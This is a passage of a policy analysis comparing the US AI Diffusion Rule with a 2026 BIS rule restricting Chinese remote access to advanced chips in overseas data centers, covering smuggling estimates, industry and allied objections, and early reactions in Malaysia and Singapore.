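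The rule would have done more about very large rentals. Tencent's 15,000 B200s could reach 10²⁶ operations in about three months at the same 40 percent rate. Under the top-tier exception, the Japanese provider would have had to promise not to rent them out for a training run of that size. A Malaysian operator with an ordinary license would have made no such promise, but the Chinese company would have needed a license to take the finished weights home, and BIS would presumably have refused it. The company might have avoided needing that license by publishing the weights, or perhaps by leaving them in Malaysia and running the model from there.

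The rule restricted smaller rentals mainly by limiting how many chips a country could have. This would probably have had some effect, since Chinese customers would have been competing with everyone else for a limited supply. But Malaysia's basic cap alone had room for about 20 rentals of 2,400 H100s, and well over a hundred other countries had their own caps.

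## The case for the Diffusion Rule, the objections and what replaced it

In defending the Diffusion Rule, Biden officials mostly argued that companies should train the most advanced models in the United States or close partner countries, that chips would keep leaking to China unless Washington capped chip exports to whole countries, and that BIS could run the system this required. Closing the loophole was a smaller part of their case. Critics disputed all three arguments, and the Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply with it.

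### Keeping the most advanced training at home

In its fact sheet, the White House said it was essential that the United States not "offshore this critical technology" and that "the world's AI runs on American rails." Briefing reporters, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, compared AI to chips and batteries, industries that the United States had let move abroad and was now spending hundreds of billions of dollars to bring back. There was also a security reason. Washington can set rules for a data center in Virginia and trusts the Japanese government to protect one in Japan, but it has less influence over data centers in most other countries.

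Keeping AI in the United States somewhat conflicts with supplying it to the world. The officials compromised by keeping the largest training runs at home and letting companies run finished models almost anywhere. The limits on where American cloud companies could put their chips served the same purpose, though the White House expected these companies could still place hundreds of thousands of chips abroad.

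The chip and cloud industries replied that buyers who could not get enough American chips would turn to China. A week before the rule was released, Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, wrote in a blog post that it would shrink the global chip market for US firms by 80 percent and hand it to the Chinese. That figure is hard to believe, since US customers alone accounted for nearly half of Nvidia's revenue at the time. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade group, warned more cautiously that the rule could cede strategic markets to competitors.

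Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a better version of the argument in February 2025. He wrote that customers in the middle tier had begun to worry about whether they could count on American supply, and that this would be a gift to China's AI sector. A company planning a data center in Poland needs to know it will be able to expand, so a cap could have deterred it from choosing American suppliers long before the country reached the limit. Smith wanted to drop the caps and keep the security standards. Microsoft stood to gain from the change, but in January it had said it was confident it could comply with the rule.

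The officials' best reply was that China had few comparable chips to sell, and the evidence from 2025 mostly supports them. Jeffrey Kessler, Trump's head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 advanced chips that year and would sell most of them in China. A Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Huawei chips in May, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. Even if each of those chips had matched an H100, which they did not, 3,000 would have been 6 percent of Malaysia's basic cap under the Diffusion Rule. Bloomberg reported in July that Huawei was offering a few thousand chips to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not closed a deal.

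So a country that reached its cap in 2025 could not simply have switched to Huawei. This is weaker evidence about 2027, the last year of the caps, because Chinese production could grow by then and the caps would have given buyers a reason to help a second supplier get started.

### Why cap whole countries

BIS can refuse a license to a suspicious buyer, but the people behind it can set up another company and try again. Sullivan said the rule would counter "serious circumvention." A national cap does this crudely, by limiting the total number of chips that buyers in a country can divert or rent out.

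Smuggling appears to have been a large problem. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, which would be roughly a million chips if they were all H100s. The public evidence is indirect. China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times the exports Taiwan records to China, probably because many servers travel through other countries. Not all of them are AI servers, but those that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers. The analysts work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells the underlying data, and outsiders cannot check their total.

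Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that checks on individual buyers fail. The United States had hardly tried such checks in Malaysia or Indonesia, where most sales needed no license. BIS could have started by licensing buyers in the countries where it saw the most diversion.

Allied governments objected more to the ranking of countries than to the caps on chips. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. On the day the rule was released, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about the restrictions on "selected EU Member States and their companies." They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The EU is supposed to be a single market, but a German company sending a large number of chips to its own data center in Poland would have needed a license or other authorization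 from Washington.

The officials could reply that small orders, approved data center operators and government assurances all offered ways around the caps. This is a good answer for a Polish hospital that needs a few hundred chips, but a weaker one for the Polish government, which would have stayed in the middle tier even after giving every assurance. The government might also have had to rely on American cloud companies for most of its supply, since they could bring in chips without using up the cap.

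The rule had supporters in the industry. Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models, endorsed it in April 2025 and wanted parts of it made stricter. It proposed lowering the limit for small orders, because smugglers could place many of them, while letting middle-tier countries with secure data centers obtain more chips through agreements between governments. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and does not sell chips, so it had less to lose from the rule than Nvidia. Anthropic's examples of smuggling included chips hidden in fake baby bumps and packed with live lobsters, and Nvidia dismissed them as "tall tales."

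### Whether BIS could run it

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass" of more than 200 pages (41 in the Federal Register's smaller print) that was "drafted in secret." The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the administration had rushed it out days before a change of president and "without any meaningful input from industry."

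The White House said it had spent ten months talking to companies, members of Congress and foreign governments. Both sides may be right, because officials can consult a company for months without showing it a draft. BIS also gave exporters 120 days from publication before most requirements applied. Raimondo said she fully expected that the next administration might change the rule in response to comments. That was realistic for an interim final rule issued a week before the end of a presidency, but the prospect of changes meant that nobody could rely on the caps when planning a data center.

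The complaint about complexity was stronger. BIS would have had to count licensed chips in well over a hundred countries, inspect security plans, read operators' reports twice a year and negotiate with dozens of governments. Its budget of about $191 million a year also had to cover every other kind of export control. Even Anthropic asked for more enforcement funding. The system might have worked with a larger BIS and a few years of practice, but the rule didn't expand the bureau or give it that time.

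### BIS drops the rule

BIS announced on May 13, 2025, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and planned to rescind it. Exporters were due to start complying two days later. The public comment period was still open until May 15, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The Federal Register's record of the BIS (2025) rule lists 67 comments.

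BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." These were essentially the objections that the industry and allies had raised. BIS did not argue that Chinese companies should be free to rent chips. On the same day, it warned that exporters might need a license if they knew a foreign cloud provider would train models for Chinese customers in support of weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training, which remained legal.

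The Trump administration preferred to bargain with countries one at a time. That same month, it agreed with the United Arab Emirates on a framework for AI cooperation. In July 2026, BIS (2026) issued a rule promising the Emirati government and approved companies license-free access to advanced chips. The Diffusion Rule would have treated the Emirates as an ordinary middle-tier country.

The Diffusion Rule's text stayed in the regulations, though, and BIS took more than a year to resolve the doubts this raised about older license requirements (Holland & Knight, 2026).

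### The remote-access rule

BIS released the replacement, another interim final rule, on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, the Singaporean firm that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

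BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in Stan's (2026) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* had never seen that happen with a BIS rule before. The scandal probably affected the timing more than the idea, since Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had already described plans for a "cut-down AI diffusion rule."

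The main part of the new rule requires a license to export advanced chips, or transfer them abroad, if the exporter or transferor knows that they will go to a data center that gives customers headquartered in China or another bottom-tier country more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers networked to work as a unit count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster between two buildings.

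The requirement also applies when an operator starts renting to Chinese customers after the chips have arrived, even if it bought the chips from someone else. Operators that were already renting out that much have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." The wording suggests that BIS may cut off new chips to operators that miss the deadline.

BIS will decide applications case by case. That is more lenient than the presumption of denial for selling the same chips to a Chinese company, and it gives whichever administration is in office a lot of discretion. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could presumably keep renting chips for its video recommendations, but the operator would have to make sure ByteDance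 was not also using them to train a chatbot.

Under the second part, exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The exemption does not apply to the rule on Chinese customers, so Amazon can import chips into Malaysia without a license but still needs one if it will rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies there.

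| | Diffusion Rule | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where exporters need a license | Worldwide, with an exception for the top tier | The countries covered in 2023, plus five more |
| Limit per country | 50,000 H100s over three years, or more with special approval | None |
| Renting to Chinese companies | Limits mainly on training the most advanced models and on military uses | License needed above 12 million TPP, for training or inference |
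| Chips already abroad | Could stay without a new license | License needed to rent them to Chinese companies above the threshold |
| US cloud companies | Advance approval, with limits on how much they could put abroad | Exempt from the five-country license if the exporter reports monthly |
| Unpublished model weights | License needed for the most advanced | No special control |

### Would a narrower rule have been enough?

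The narrower design looks clearly better for closing the loophole. In the example of the 300 servers in Malaysia, BIS would probably have approved the purchase under the Diffusion Rule without learning about the Chinese customer. Under the new rule, the rental is more than three times the threshold. The seller therefore needs a license if it knows about the customer, and the operator needs one if it finds the customer later. Splitting the purchase across two years no longer helps, because the threshold depends on how much computing power the customer gets.

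The Chinese developer could instead rent 600 H100s from each of four unrelated operators and stay below the threshold at all of them. It would have trouble training one large model that way, since connecting the sites might make them count as a single data center. But a smaller cluster of 750 H100s, at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about four months. The threshold is low enough to slow down a company like Alibaba considerably, but a start-up willing to wait could work within it.

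Enforcement without a cap also depends on what sellers and operators know. BIS requires them to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, but shell companies like the one reported between Alibaba and Megaspeed can hide the owners. A cap avoids this weakness because it limits the supply of chips regardless of who the customer is.

In the new rule, BIS also partly concedes the Biden officials' second point. It requires licenses for every non-American buyer in five countries, evidently because it thought checks on Chinese customers were not enough there. But it chose only five countries and set no caps, which supports the critics who thought Washington could deal with Malaysia without rationing chips to Poland or Switzerland.

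The new rule doesn't support everything the critics proposed. Smith's plan to keep the security standards and drop the caps would have left most Chinese rentals legal, since those standards put few limits on customers. The new rule also makes no attempt to keep frontier training in the United States and partner countries, so it offers little evidence on whether the caps were needed for that.

Neither design covers data centers inside the United States. Nanos and his co-authors point out that a Chinese company can still legally build one there and use it from abroad. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows but does not entirely overturn BIS's old position that cloud computing is not an export.

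### First reactions

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called the rule "an important step" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Singapore's government was more guarded. In *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, Garekar (2026) reports that two ministries were studying the measure and exploring with Washington how to secure "trusted access for Singapore companies." Garekar expects a two-tier market in which Singaporean operators need licenses and their American competitors do not. The Europeans made much the same complaint in 2025, though it now concerns five countries instead of most of the world.

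Malaysia has a lot at stake because data centers and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the government told operators to comply with the US rules. When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on November 24, Malaysia's trade ministry had data center operators told not to serve them.

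In *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026), a property consultant in Johor, the center of the Malaysian boom, said that capital had not fled but had "become more selective," and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. About a week after the rule took effect, an anonymous source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian project guessed that up to half of the future capacity that operators had signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen."

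Suppliers seem to have reacted fastest. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. They also mention reports that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips and that banks have paused loans. The operators' 90 days end in February, and BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.
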